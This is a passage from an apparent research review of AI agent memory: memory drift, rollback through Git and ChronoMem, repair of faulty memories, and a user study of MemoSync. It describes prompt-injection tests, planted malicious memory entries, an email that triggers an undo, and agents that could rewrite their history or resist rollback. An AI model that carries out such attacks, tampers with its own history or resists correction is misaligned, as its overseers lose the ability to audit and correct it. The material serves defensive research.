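The cautionary prompt helped somewhat on average, mostly in sales. But for two models, Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS-36B, unsafe responses in sales rose from 80% to 100% when Liu and colleagues added it. Each scenario had ten cases, so the rise was two responses per model, which is weak evidence that the prompt backfired.

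In one case from the same report, accumulated experience did no harm. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that keeps its core instructions in a "SOUL file", which it can edit. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent, running on MiniMax-M2.1, rewrote its SOUL file extensively. The researchers gave the rewritten file to four models and tested them against 30 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages to make an agent do things like reveal its access keys. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and by one for each of the other two models.

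Liu and colleagues think the agents learned caution from the forum, where about a third of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. So the direction of the drift probably depends on what an agent is exposed to. However, all four models used the same rewritten file, and spotting a hidden instruction is a different skill from resisting the temptation to seek good ratings. The agents also stored what they learned in new notes, logs, code and skill files. Someone who compared only versions of the SOUL file would have missed those changes.

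### Experience following

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store each task together with what they did. When a new task arrives, the harness adds the most similar stored tasks to the prompt as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern the researchers call experience following. They found it in an agent that answers questions from hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, and the pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

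Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying. Xiong and colleagues found stronger evidence of copying when they let the driving agent retrieve the same cases as before but replaced its own stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so the agent was evidently using the stored outputs. It can therefore copy a mistake, store the result as a new case, and later copy that too.

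They then compared several ways of deciding what to store. All the agents started with a small set of examples. A strict check compared each new output with the correct answer, or, for driving, accepted a path that was close enough to the correct one. A looser check asked a language model for its opinion. In two of the conditions, the harness also deleted any record that had led to poor results on average after the agent had used it a certain number of times. These are the success rates:

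| What the memory contained | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Cases that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

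On the hospital records and driving tasks, storing every case was clearly worse than storing none. The strict check did best on all three tasks, which is good evidence for examining entries one at a time. No person did the checking, although Xiong and colleagues call it human evaluation. Software compared outputs with an answer key, which a real reviewer seldom has.

Deletion helped when the strict check also judged the results. Most of the deleted records had passed that check when they were added, so they were acceptable answers but poor examples. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. A reviewer couldn't have spotted these records just by checking whether they were correct, because the problem showed only in the agent's performance when it used them. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%,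 well below what it achieved with the starting examples alone. The history of how a record performed is therefore useful only if somebody can measure success reliably.

### Personal preferences in professional work

Memories can also affect tasks that have nothing to do with them. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied the settings an agent chooses when it uses a tool. In one example, the agent remembers that its user likes to skim novels. When it then has to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a "quick" check of the data over a "comprehensive" one.

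Their benchmark, MemDrift, has 105 such scenarios, three for each combination of five personal traits and seven professional fields. The traits are impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, tolerance of risk and self-reliance. The agent does each task with no memories, with neutral personal memories, and with five or six memories that reveal the trait. Dabas and colleagues then count the important settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. If a task has n important settings and d of them get worse, the degradation rate is r = d/n, and the drift is

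Δ = r(trait memories) − r(neutral memories)

Subtracting the neutral rate removes any harm caused by merely having memories in the prompt. Across eight models, the degradation rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Dabas and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case stress test. To check whether the effect depended on memories that shared words with the tool's settings, they swapped memories between scenarios to avoid that overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. The memories described users' preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about lessons an agent draws from its own work.

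Dabas and colleagues examined the internal activity of one open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to see how the memories had this effect. They recorded how the activity changed when the prompt gave an explicit instruction, such as to favour speed. The trait memories shifted the activity in the same direction. When the researchers shifted it back as the model chose a setting, the model chose the correct value in 49 of 66 cases it had previously got wrong. The model apparently treats a fact about somebody's private life as a general instruction.

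Memory software can strengthen this tendency. Dabas and colleagues tested three memory frameworks and found that they often removed the personal context when they stored a preference. "She skims novels" could become something like "prefers quick checks", much as the PDF lesson lost its clause about tablets. The model then has no information showing that the preference concerns novels.

Dabas and colleagues also used a language model to scan 6,062 publicly listed tools for settings that such memories could influence. The model flagged 608 of them, or 10%. They then wrote memories designed to cause drift in each of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, chosen at random, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made a project public when it should have been private, which would have exposed code subject to health-privacy rules. The tests ran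 on copies of the tools, so nothing was exposed.

The scanner is clearly better than chance, but 608 isn't a reliable count of susceptible tools. If 6% of the 5,454 unflagged tools are also susceptible, the scanner missed more than 300. Neither figure measures mistakes that agents have made in practice.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral rate of 0.07. A separate filter removed every trait memory from MemDrift, where the personal memories are unrelated to the tasks. On 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant ones and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. It could miss, for example, that a user who follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics probably wants vegetarian meals.

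### Retesting on a fixed set of tasks

A reviewer who approves memory entries one at a time can judge whether each is true and looks harmless, but an entry's effect on the agent's conduct also depends on the other entries, the prompt and the task. This is a reason to give the agent the same tasks before and after its memory changes and compare what it does. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests before any self-modification takes effect, but they haven't tested how well this works.

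The evidence supports retesting in addition to reviewing entries, not instead of it. On hospital records, the strict check produced three times the accuracy of storing everything. A careful reviewer might also have caught the unreasonable refund before round 60, in which case the cause was one bad entry rather than a hidden pattern. In MemDrift, too, a few trait memories among neutral ones were enough to cause nearly the full drift. But no reviewer would delete a note about skimming novels, because nothing in it suggests that it could affect work on a product catalogue.

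The retest set needs to include requests that the agent should refuse, because SE-Agent would have passed a programming test even as its refusal rate fell sharply. For the office assistant, one such request could be an invoice for 6,000 euros from a supplier who is in a hurry. The tasks also need to vary, since the overfitted puzzle memories still worked on exact repeats. Many harnesses retrieve only records that resemble the current task, so a harmful record about refunds may never reach the context window unless a test task resembles a refund request.

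The size of the set matters as well. If a new memory changes the agent's conduct in a share p of situations, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, ten tasks have a 40% chance of revealing the change, and 59 tasks are needed for a 95% chance. Ten queries were enough at round 60 because the agent's conduct had changed so widely. Even then, testing every ten rounds would have let the agent hand out refunds for several rounds before anyone noticed. Random tasks are almost useless for checking a rule that matters in one task out of a thousand, so somebody has to write a test for that rule.

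Each test also needs a comparison without the memory, as the sales results show. Models vary from run to run, so a rise from two unsafe answers to four in a set of ten may be due to chance. Repeating the tests takes computing time but little reviewer time, as long as a program can judge the answers.

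## Tests of version control and rollback for agent memory

A retest can show that the office assistant has started to behave differently, but somebody still has to find the edit responsible and undo it. Programmers do this for code with Git, and several teams have applied Git, or something like it, to agent memory. Most of their tests measure how well an agent performs with such a memory, and few check whether anyone can undo a bad change.

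### One bad update and its repair

Suppose the harness saves the assistant's file as a Git commit after every update. On Tuesday evening the file has its usual four entries. On Wednesday somebody mentions that the sales team now meets on Wednesdays. The model corrects the day and, while tidying up, drops the rule about outside mail. The harness saves the new version with a note from the model, "Update sales meeting day". The note is true, and a person who read only the notes would never learn that the rule had gone. The diff shows it:

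```
- Rule: send no mail outside the company.
  Fact: invoices above 5,000 euros need Ms Lindt's approval.
- Fact: the sales team meets on Tuesdays at ten.
+ Fact: the sales team meets on Wednesdays at ten.
  Lesson: send reports to the sales team as PDF, because
  their tablets cannot open spreadsheets.
```

A minus marks text found only in the old version, and a plus marks text found only in the new one. A manager who reads this on Friday can repair the file most simply by copying the missing line back. The manager can also revert the commit, which makes Git add a new commit that undoes Wednesday's changes and leaves later ones alone. This restores the rule but also the old meeting day. A reset instead returns the file to Tuesday's version and drops every commit since then from the visible history. Lyzr, whose GitAgent keeps its memory in Git, advises users to revert rather than reset,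 because a reset destroys the audit trail.

If the manager knows which sentence is missing but not when it disappeared, Git can search the history for the commit that removed it. If the manager knows only that the assistant is behaving badly, they can run the retest set on the version halfway through the history, discard the half that cannot contain the fault, and repeat. With 64 versions, this takes six rounds. This method assumes that one edit caused the change and that the tests give stable results. If the behavior shifted gradually, or a test passes by luck, the search can end at a commit that did not cause the problem.

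Git also allows branches, which are separate lines of versions. A second model could reorganise a copy of the file on a branch while the assistant keeps working with the main version, and a merge would then combine the two. If one copy gives the meeting day as Wednesday and the other as Thursday, Git reports a conflict and leaves it for someone to resolve. But if one copy has lost the rule and the other hasn't changed that part of the file, Git treats the loss as an intended deletion and removes the rule from the merged version without warning.

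### The same loss in a full rewrite

The diff above is easy to read because the model left most of the file alone. Suppose it had rewritten the whole file instead:

```
- Rule: send no mail outside the company.
- Fact: invoices above 5,000 euros need Ms Lindt's approval.
- Fact: the sales team meets on Tuesdays at ten.
- Lesson: send reports to the sales team as PDF, because
- their tablets cannot open spreadsheets.
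+ Sales team: meets Wednesdays at ten. Reports go out as PDF,
+ since the team's tablets cannot open spreadsheets.
+ Finance: Ms Lindt approves any invoice over 5,000 euros.
```

The rule is still missing, but now Git marks every line. Git compares text, so it marks a harmless rewording and a lost rule in the same way. To find the loss, a reader has to match each old entry with its new wording and notice that one has no counterpart. This is manageable with four entries but slow and dull with two hundred, and a tired reader will probably conclude that the model merely rephrased everything.

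This is a second argument for letting a model add and delete entries but not reword them. That restriction improved accuracy in the puzzle experiments, and it would also keep the diffs short. After each update, a program can check that the exact wording of rules people have marked is still there, but this check doesn't work for facts and lessons that the model is supposed to reword.

### Two designs built on Git

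Letta's earlier agents edited their memory with MemGPT-style tools. Its coding agent now keeps its memory in a folder of text files and uses Git to record every change as a commit. Letta's *MemFS* documentation describes this as the default for new agents on its service, and people can open and edit the files themselves.

The harness loads all files in a folder named "system" into the model's prompt. For other files, the prompt includes only names and short descriptions until the model opens them. The agent may move files in and out of the folder. If the assistant moved the file containing its rule about outside mail out of the folder, Git would report a renamed file with no altered lines, but the model would start its next session without the rule in its prompt. A reviewer therefore has to check where a file is as well as what it contains.

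Letta also runs a background process that rereads recent conversations, writes what seems important into a separate copy of the memory, and merges the result automatically. Another routine, which Letta calls defragmentation, backs up the memory and then has a model split large files, merge duplicates and rebuild everything as 15 to 25 files. The backup is a sensible precaution, but reorganising so much at once makes the diff very hard to read, and Letta has published no figures on how often the routine loses something.

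The Git Context Controller, or GCC, is a research design for long tasks. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Git Context Controller*, gave agents four commands: commit, branch, merge and context, the last of which retrieves earlier material. Each project has a shared roadmap. Each branch has a file of commit records and a log of everything the agent observed, thought and did. A commit turns the recent history H(t) into a record with three parts:

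(I(t), S(t), D(t)) = COMMIT(H(t), S(t−1))

I is the purpose of the branch, D describes the latest work in detail, and S summarises all progress so far. The model writes each S from the previous one, so information lost from one summary is also missing from later ones unless the model goes back to the log. In the experiments, when the agent requested a branch's history, it saw only the latest record. The older records and the log stayed on disk, and the agent could ask for them.

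Wu and colleagues tested GCC with Claude 4 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and added its parts in stages:

| Parts in use | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Roadmap and commits | 69.1% |
| Also full logs and retrieval | 75.3% |
| Also data about the project's structure | 77.8% |
| Also branches and merges | 80.2% |

Saving summaries at milestones added only 1.9 points, while the logs and the means to search them added 6.2. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which raw records helped more than lessons. The full system made about 111 tool calls per problem, compared with 84 for the best competing method, so extra work may explain part of its lead.

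None of these tests planted a bad memory and had the agent or a person restore an earlier version. GCC's four commands don't include one for rollback, although the underlying Git repository would allow it. *Lore* (2026), which proposes storing the reasons for code changes in commit messages, classes GCC as a tool for organising an agent's working memory within a session. Wu and colleagues claim that GCC also lets a new agent resume where another stopped, but their benchmarks consist of separate tasks.

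### ChronoMem and requests to undo

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, tested rollback itself. They built their system on Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source harness. Whenever the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem appends the event to a log and saves a snapshot, a complete copy of the memory at that moment. If e(1), e(2) and so on are the logged events, version j is

S(v(j)) = snap(e(1), …, e(t(j)))

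where t(j) is the number of the last event it includes. Complete copies make restoring quick but take up space. If every write adds one entry, 1,000 writes leave 1,000 snapshots with about half a million entries between them.

A user can ask for a rollback in ordinary language, for instance "go back to when the sales team met on Tuesdays". ChronoMem handles the request in these steps:

1. It searches short descriptions of what changed in each version, once by keyword and once by similarity of meaning.
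2. It combines the two rankings by giving each version the sum of 1/(k + rank), where k is usually 60. A version that comes first in one search and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032.
3. A separate model reorders the best candidates.
4. ChronoMem restores the snapshot of the top candidate and deletes all later versions.
5. If the agent uses an external search index, ChronoMem then tries to bring it into line.

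To test this, Su and colleagues fed agents entire conversations from two benchmarks, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench, before asking them to go back to an earlier point. The agents then had to answer questions as if the later events had never happened. The researchers generated the requests to go back from the benchmarks' annotations and had a language model rephrase some of them.

ChronoMem ranked the correct version first in only 20.5% of the LoCoMo cases and among its top five in 38.9%. Its first choice was within two versions of the correct one in 31.2%. For MemoryAgentBench, the published first-place rate is 33.4% in a results table but 39.4% in the accompanying text.

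These rates may not carry over to ordinary use. The requests contained no dates, and a real user who said "as it was last Tuesday" would make the search much easier. But Su and colleagues discarded requests that didn't identify exactly one point in the history, and real users will often be vague.

For the questions, they used three small models and compared ChronoMem with cheaper substitutes for rollback. These are the LoCoMo results as F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one:

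| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to forget, memory unchanged | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Whole history in the prompt, with the same instruction | 19.3% | 20.6% | 13.5% |
| Retrieval of relevant entries only | 28.9% | 27.1% | 19.4% |
| ChronoMem | 36.1% | 38.5% | 31.3% |

The gap between 36.1% and 2.3% overstates ChronoMem's advantage. The same Llama model scored 19.3% when given the instruction and the full history, so the 2.3% probably reflects missing information as well as a failure to forget. Retrieval is a better comparison, and ChronoMem beat it with every model, by 7 to 12 points on LoCoMo and 14 to 21 on MemoryAgentBench. ChronoMem also did best at summarising the history up to the chosen point, but its scores were low. With Llama on MemoryAgentBench, it scored 13%, compared with 8% for the next best method.

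ChronoMem answered many questions correctly even though it often chose the wrong version, probably because neighbouring versions share most of their contents, so the wrong one often contains the fact that the question asks about. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the later events were gone from memory. Su and colleagues planned to record answers that relied on later facts, which would have measured this directly, but they don't report a count. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading agents, and a stronger model might be better at following instructions to ignore information.

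When ChronoMem rolls memory back, it deletes the later versions, which is a serious drawback for oversight. If the assistant mails a price list to a competitor on Thursday and somebody rolls its memory back on Friday, an investigator can no longer examine the version it was using when it sent the list. Going back too far is even worse, because ChronoMem then deletes the version that the user wanted. Somebody might be able to rebuild that version from the event log, but the published procedure has no step for that.

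Both problems have simple remedies. The system could restore an old version by adding it as a new one, as a Git revert does, and it could show the user the change first. Nous Research's *checkpoints and rollback* page describes a command in Hermes Agent that shows the diff between the present state and a checkpoint before a restore. The command covers the agent's working files and not its memory, but it would be easy to do the same for memory. Given ChronoMem's accuracy, showing the user five candidates with their diffs would be much safer than making a single automatic choice.

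Su and colleagues chose to restore the whole memory so that all the entries would come from the same moment. Google's Vertex AI, a commercial service, instead stores a history for each memory entry. Restoring a single entry keeps everything else the agent has learned, but entries from different dates may then contradict one another.

### What Git adds for the agent and for people

*GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, Abhishek and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether version control also makes agents better at their work, which would be another reason to adopt it. Its system saves each step of an agent's reasoning as a commit, and the agent searches its memory with Git commands. The paper compared Git with a plain text file, a graph, a database that searches by similarity, and no memory.

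No kind of memory reliably helped on new problems. The largest test used 500 mathematics problems and a 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 66.6% of them without memory, 65.8% with Git and 68.2% with the similarity database. These differences could be due to chance. Having the model answer five times and taking the most common answer raised its score to 70.0%, the only reliable gain in that test.

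An earlier trial with 40 science questions showed a 15-point gain for Git. Shekar and colleagues repeated the trial with 98 questions before drawing a conclusion, and the gain shrank to one point. Among the other methods, the text file went from worst to best. Many claims about agent memory rest on samples of 40 or fewer.

They then varied how closely a stored example resembled the new problem:

| Stored example | Gain, 7B model | Gain, 32B model |
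|---|---|---|
| The same problem | +12.0 points | +28.5 points |
| The same problem in other words | +13.5 | +22.5 |
| Same method, different numbers | −4.1 | −3.6 |
| Same subject | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Unrelated | −2.5 | +1.0 |

Only the gains in the first two rows are larger than chance would explain. The models evidently benefited from finding an answer but didn't learn the method from a worked example, and the larger model was no better at learning it. By contrast, ACE's lessons brought gains on AppWorld. The difference probably lies in the tasks, since AppWorld's apps follow the same conventions in every task, whereas a new mathematics problem shares little with the last one. Shekar and colleagues note that they tested short lessons and worked examples on fairly small models, not full records on leading ones.

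The case for Git then rests on what it lets people do. Using Git takes about 15 milliseconds per write and 48 per search. Shekar and colleagues searched the history for leaked correct answers and found none. They also tested merging by giving two agents' memories five lessons that contradicted each other. Git reported all five as conflicts, while joining the memories without Git kept every contradiction and gave no warning.

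This worked only because each topic had its own file. When the system named files after their contents, two contradictory lessons got different names, and Git merged them without reporting a conflict. The lessons were also placeholders written for the test. Real notes on one topic may be scattered over several files, as the office assistant's remarks about invoices could be. Nobody measured whether people who had the diffs found more errors than people who didn't.

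Guo (2026) argues in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* that Git inherently solves several problems of agent memory. Guo's tool, Rekal, records conversations between programmers and coding agents in an append-only log and links each one to the commit it produced. A team shares a conversation only after the resulting code has passed review and been merged into the main version, so the model doesn't decide alone what enters the shared memory.

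That outside check covers only the code. A reviewer can approve a correct repair without reading the conversation that led to it, which may contain a false explanation of why the old code failed. That false explanation would then enter the shared memory along with the repair.

Guo, who built Rekal, tested it with 15 questions on each of two collections of files. A single language model judged whether the material Rekal retrieved was sufficient to answer each question. On the software project, a mode that gathers scattered remarks about a decision scored 0.83 out of 1, while fetching single past sessions scored 0.07. That gap is large even for 15 questions, but Guo acknowledges that most of the other differences could be due to chance. The test shows that a Git history can be useful to consult, but it doesn't involve restoring anything.

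### Actions and copies that rollback does not reach

The competitor still has the price list after the manager restores the rule on Friday. Restoring old memory can also cause new damage. Suppose the assistant paid a supplier on Wednesday and noted the payment in its file. If the manager then restores the whole file to Tuesday's version, the note disappears, and the assistant may pay the invoice again. Ding and colleagues warn of this duplication, and also that an agent may reuse a permission after a rollback has erased the record of its first use. The record of payments and permissions therefore has to stay outside the memory that people roll back.

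Rolling back a memory file also leaves any session in progress unchanged. If the model read the damaged file before someone repaired it, the damaged text is still in its context window. The harness has to start a new session or reload the memory.

Search indexes can also keep old text after a rollback. ChronoMem updates an external index only after restoring the memory and does not guarantee that the update will succeed, so the agent might still retrieve an entry that the restored memory no longer contains. Rekal's approach is more robust because it treats the index as disposable and rebuilds it from the log.

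Copies of an error are hardest to find when the agent has reworded them. If the assistant writes a weekly summary from its notes, or passes a lesson to another agent, the error spreads under different wording. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied compaction) examines how to repair such damage. Its method relies on a harness that records which memories and tool results each step of a task used. Once somebody has identified a faulty memory, the method follows these links forward from it. It keeps steps that have independent support and has the model redo the rest where the final answer depends on them.

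They tried it on 150 simulated tasks in shopping, travel and customer support, each with one to three planted faults. After each repair, they checked the new answer. If it was correct, they put the same question to a fresh agent with the repaired memory. Their percentages translate into these counts:

| Repair | Correct at first | Still correct when asked again | Model calls per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
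| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 51 | 29 | 4.1 |
| Erase all memory | 61 | 49 | 4.0 |
| Have a language model plan the repair | 116 | 102 | 9.8 |
| Follow the recorded links, redo what the answer needs | 128 | 94 | 5.7 |
| Follow the recorded links, redo all steps | 126 | 117 | 24.0 |

Deleting the memories the agent had used repaired the answer for good in only 29 of 150 cases. The new method produced the most correct answers at first, but by the stricter standard it did worse than a language model that planned the repair. Redoing every step worked best but used about four times as many model calls. Most relapses under the new method involved outdated facts that the agent had not deleted or replaced.

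All these methods started from a correct diagnosis, which is often the difficult part in practice. The test also provides less evidence about reworded copies than its design suggests. The method examined 143 derived memories, judged that 141 had enough independent support to stay, and removed none. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that anyone who claims a recovery should list which copies they repaired and tested and which they couldn't reach. In the office, that list would include the weekly summaries and any other agent that had read the file.

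Some errors are also part of entries that people want to keep. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, includes a test with 30 malicious entries planted in an agent's memory. When the malicious instruction was part of an otherwise true entry from a trusted source, every automatic method that kept the true part failed to remove the instruction. Such an entry might read "Ms Lindt approves invoices above 5,000 euros, except when the supplier is in a hurry". *memorywire* sets these entries aside for a person to examine. A version history helps if an older version has the sentence without the exception. If both parts were written at the same time, there is no clean version to restore, and a person has to rewrite the entry.

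### Losses that nobody notices

People roll back a memory file when they suspect a fault. If the assistant does 20 tasks a day and the rule about outside mail matters in one task out of 1,000, the rule comes up about once every 50 working days. By then, the file may have 50 more commits. The history has to go back at least that far, but old versions take up storage. Hermes Agent lets users delete old checkpoints to save space, and a sample command in its documentation keeps only three days' worth. That may be enough for working files, where mistakes tend to show quickly, but it would be far too short for rarely used rules.

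When an error is discovered late, restoring a whole version also discards more correct notes, in this case 50 days' worth. Copying back the missing line or reverting the bad commit avoids this loss, but if later edits changed the same lines, the revert causes a Git conflict that someone has to resolve by hand.

Keeping versions doesn't shorten the delay. Somebody still has to read the diffs, run the retests, or have a program compare the current file with a list of rules it must contain. Holding each change for a person's approval would catch some losses before they took effect, if the person noticed them.

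### Keeping the history out of the agent's reach

All of this assumes that the old versions are intact. Letta's agents manage their memory through a full terminal, so they can run Git commands that delete or rewrite commits. None of the studies here reports an agent doing this to hide a change. An agent could do it by accident if it cleaned up a folder that had grown too large or used a reset when it should have used a revert. It could also conceivably do it on purpose, since Everitt and colleagues' analysis implies a motive to resist a rollback.

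Git offers some protection against tampering because it identifies each commit by a hash, a code computed from the commit's contents and the hash of the commit before it. If anyone alters an old commit, its hash and those of all later commits change. But this reveals tampering only to someone who has kept a hash recorded before the change somewhere else. An agent that can rewrite the whole repository can produce a new, consistent history. Cryptographic signatures don't help either if the agent has access to the signing key.

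It is safer for the harness to make the commits and send each one to a second repository for which the agent has no password. That repository should accept new versions but refuse to replace old ones. Letta partly does this by copying the commits of cloud-based agents to its own servers. For agents that run only on a user's computer, the history stays on that computer and the user is responsible for backups.

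Control over rollback needs the same protection. If the assistant accepts undo requests in ordinary language, an email containing "go back to how things were before the mail rule" might remove the rule. Chen's remedy for pinned rules applies here too, so undo requests should come through a channel that the agent's mailbox can't reach.

A history that nobody can alter makes private facts hard to delete. If an employee asks the company to delete one, removing it from the current file leaves it in earlier commits, and the next rollback may bring it back. Ding and colleagues point out that deleting it from a strictly append-only record would break the append-only rule. Somebody other than the agent therefore needs the power to erase an entry from old versions too. That person should record when and why they did so, so that a later reader can tell a deliberate erasure from an accidental loss.

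## Studies of people reviewing and correcting agent memory

A saved history helps only if people look at it, and developers who work with coding agents seldom do. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 such developers for about an hour each and went through their conversation logs, configuration files and agent memories with them. (This is a different group from the two that studied repeated rewriting.) None of the 12 maintained the memory continuously, and ten typically checked it only when results went wrong. One opened his Codex agent's memory list during the interview and found over a thousand lines, many of them details of how old tasks had run.

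Eleven of the 12 participants said they couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied an entry. Seven had tried asking the agent to repeat what it remembered, but this only produces the agent's own account of its memory. All 12 wanted the agent to ask before writing to memory and to point out outdated or conflicting entries.

### How MemoSync works

Zhang and colleagues then built MemoSync, a system in which the agent proposes memory changes and the developer decides on them. Every entry has a scope: it applies to everything the person does, to one project, or to one session. A request from the user sets off these steps:

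1. MemoSync proposes new entries drawn from the conversation, which the user can accept, edit or dismiss.
2. It suggests entries from other projects that might help, rewritten to fit the present one.
3. It lists conflicts, duplicates and outdated entries, with a proposed fix for each.
4. It shows which entries it plans to give the agent for this request and how it expects the agent to use each one. The user can add or remove entries.
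5. The agent cites entries as it works, and the user can stop it at any citation and correct it.
6. Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation checks every entry the agent was given and reports whether the agent followed it, broke it or had no use for it.

MemoSync skips a review step when it has nothing to propose, and only approved changes reach the stored memory. In the paper's worked example, a developer is adding a payment page to an online shop. The agent cites a rule against trusting totals that come from the customer's browser, but says it is about to read the total from there. The developer notices the mismatch and stops the agent.

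### A trial with 132 participants

To test MemoSync, Zhang and colleagues recruited 136 people who had used AI coding tools and assigned them to three groups. They excluded four who failed attention checks or didn't validly complete all the sessions, which left 44 in each group. Each participant built two web applications, one for apartment rentals and one for car rentals, over two sessions each. All three groups used the same agent, Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the first group, the agent automatically updated a memory of up to 50 entries, and participants saw a summary. In the second, participants and the agent shared a text file that both could edit. The third group used MemoSync.

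After each session, participants filled out a questionnaire that showed them every entry in the memory. For each entry, they reported how closely it matched what they wanted stored, how accurately they thought the agent remembered it, and how far they thought the agent had applied it. A language model graded the finished applications and rated how far the code actually reflected each entry.

| Measure | Automatic memory | Shared text file | MemoSync |
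|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text matched what the person wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Person judged the stored text correctly | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| Gap between perceived and actual use (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Task score | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Times a person inspected the memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Times a person approved or changed something | under 1 | under 1 | 25.3 |

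MemoSync's lead over both other groups is statistically reliable on the first four measures. When the researchers also counted whether an entry had the right scope, MemoSync still matched what people wanted more often than the text file did, by 69% to 50%, but it no longer had a reliable lead over automatic memory. MemoSync users each made nearly a hundred inspections and decisions in a study that took a median of 131 minutes, yet they reported no more workload than the other two groups.

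These results are encouraging about usability, but they provide little evidence about whether people catch bad changes. The questionnaire listed only the entries still in memory, so if an agent had dropped a rule, its loss could not have lowered anyone's score.

The second measure has a different flaw. The agent had stored every listed entry in full, so the correct answer was always the top rating. A participant who trusted the system and always gave that rating would have scored 100% without knowing anything about the memory. The third measure is somewhat better because it compares people's impressions with the code itself. But agents applied most entries well in all three groups, so a participant who simply trusted the system would have been close to correct on that measure too.

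Zhang and colleagues' main theoretical claim is that the biggest obstacle is knowing what the agent's memory contains, and that people who know this can usually get the agent to act on it. The claim is plausible and fits the interviews, but its statistical support comes from an exploratory analysis that relates the second measure to how well the memory matched people's wishes. Both measures come from the same questionnaire, so people who gave high ratings throughout would produce the same pattern.

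The better task scores don't depend on the questionnaire, but they appeared in the first session, when there was little to remember. Zhang and colleagues think MemoSync was picking out useful requirements from the first request onward. Reading the proposals may also have prompted people to think harder about what they wanted. The trial compared whole systems, so it can't separate these explanations. The same agent had scored about 50% in earlier runs without accumulated memory, so neither automatic memory nor the text file seems to have helped much.

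Of the two simpler methods, automatic memory gave people a better idea of what was stored but led to worse applications than the text file did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that automatic memory's 50-entry limit and summarising removed details the agent could have reused, while the text file kept them and grew until its owners lost track of what was in it.

### A week of ordinary work

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, for at least two hours each. One left the agent working while he wrote a paper, and came back to a report that the agent had not followed one of his entries. He said he would have missed this with his previous tools. Another saw the agent cite an incorrect entry and stopped it immediately. A third, whose own notes file had passed 2,000 lines, said the proposals helped him manage his memory store better. These cases are direct evidence that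 people can catch faults this way, though nobody counted the faults they missed.

In the second half of the week's activity, six of the nine participants let the agent work for longer stretches. Their interviews suggest growing confidence, but the logs would look the same if they were paying less attention. The researchers did not check the quality of the work done in these longer stretches.

Some participants already wanted fewer confirmations. Two wanted the agent to carry out simple instructions without asking. One said that a stated preference, such as a style for naming variables, should go straight into memory. Another wanted the system to fix any error its check had found, without waiting for approval.

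### Selective oversight

Zhang and colleagues call their approach selective oversight. The agent picks out the memory entries that bear on the task and the person judges them, since nobody can read a thousand entries before every task. The trial gives this idea some support, because people with the text file judged the memory's contents least accurately even though they could read and edit all of it at any time.

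The agent picks the entries, so it also shapes what people approve. Suppose a customer asks the office assistant for a price list. The assistant selects the note about PDF files and a note with the customer's name, but leaves out the rule about outside mail. The manager sees two sensible entries and clicks "start". The check afterwards won't report a breach, because it covers only the entries the agent was given. It also runs in the same agent software, so it may repeat the agent's misreading of an entry.

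Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing research showing that language models tend to give all instructions the same priority and that people who rely on automated aids tend to miss what the aids don't flag. They also raise the question of blame. If the price list reaches a competitor, the manager is on record as having approved the selection, although she had little influence over what was in it. They recommend showing which entries the agent left out and why, and recording whether the agent or the person made each decision.

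MemoSync lets users browse the entries it didn't select, but a user who has to browse all of them ends up reading the whole memory. Pinning works better for standing rules, because the harness then loads them whatever the agent selects. MemoSync has a weaker version of pinning. When the agent violates an entry, the user can mark that entry as mandatory for the next request, and only the user can then remove it from the selection.

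### An approval gate and an agent that reviews itself

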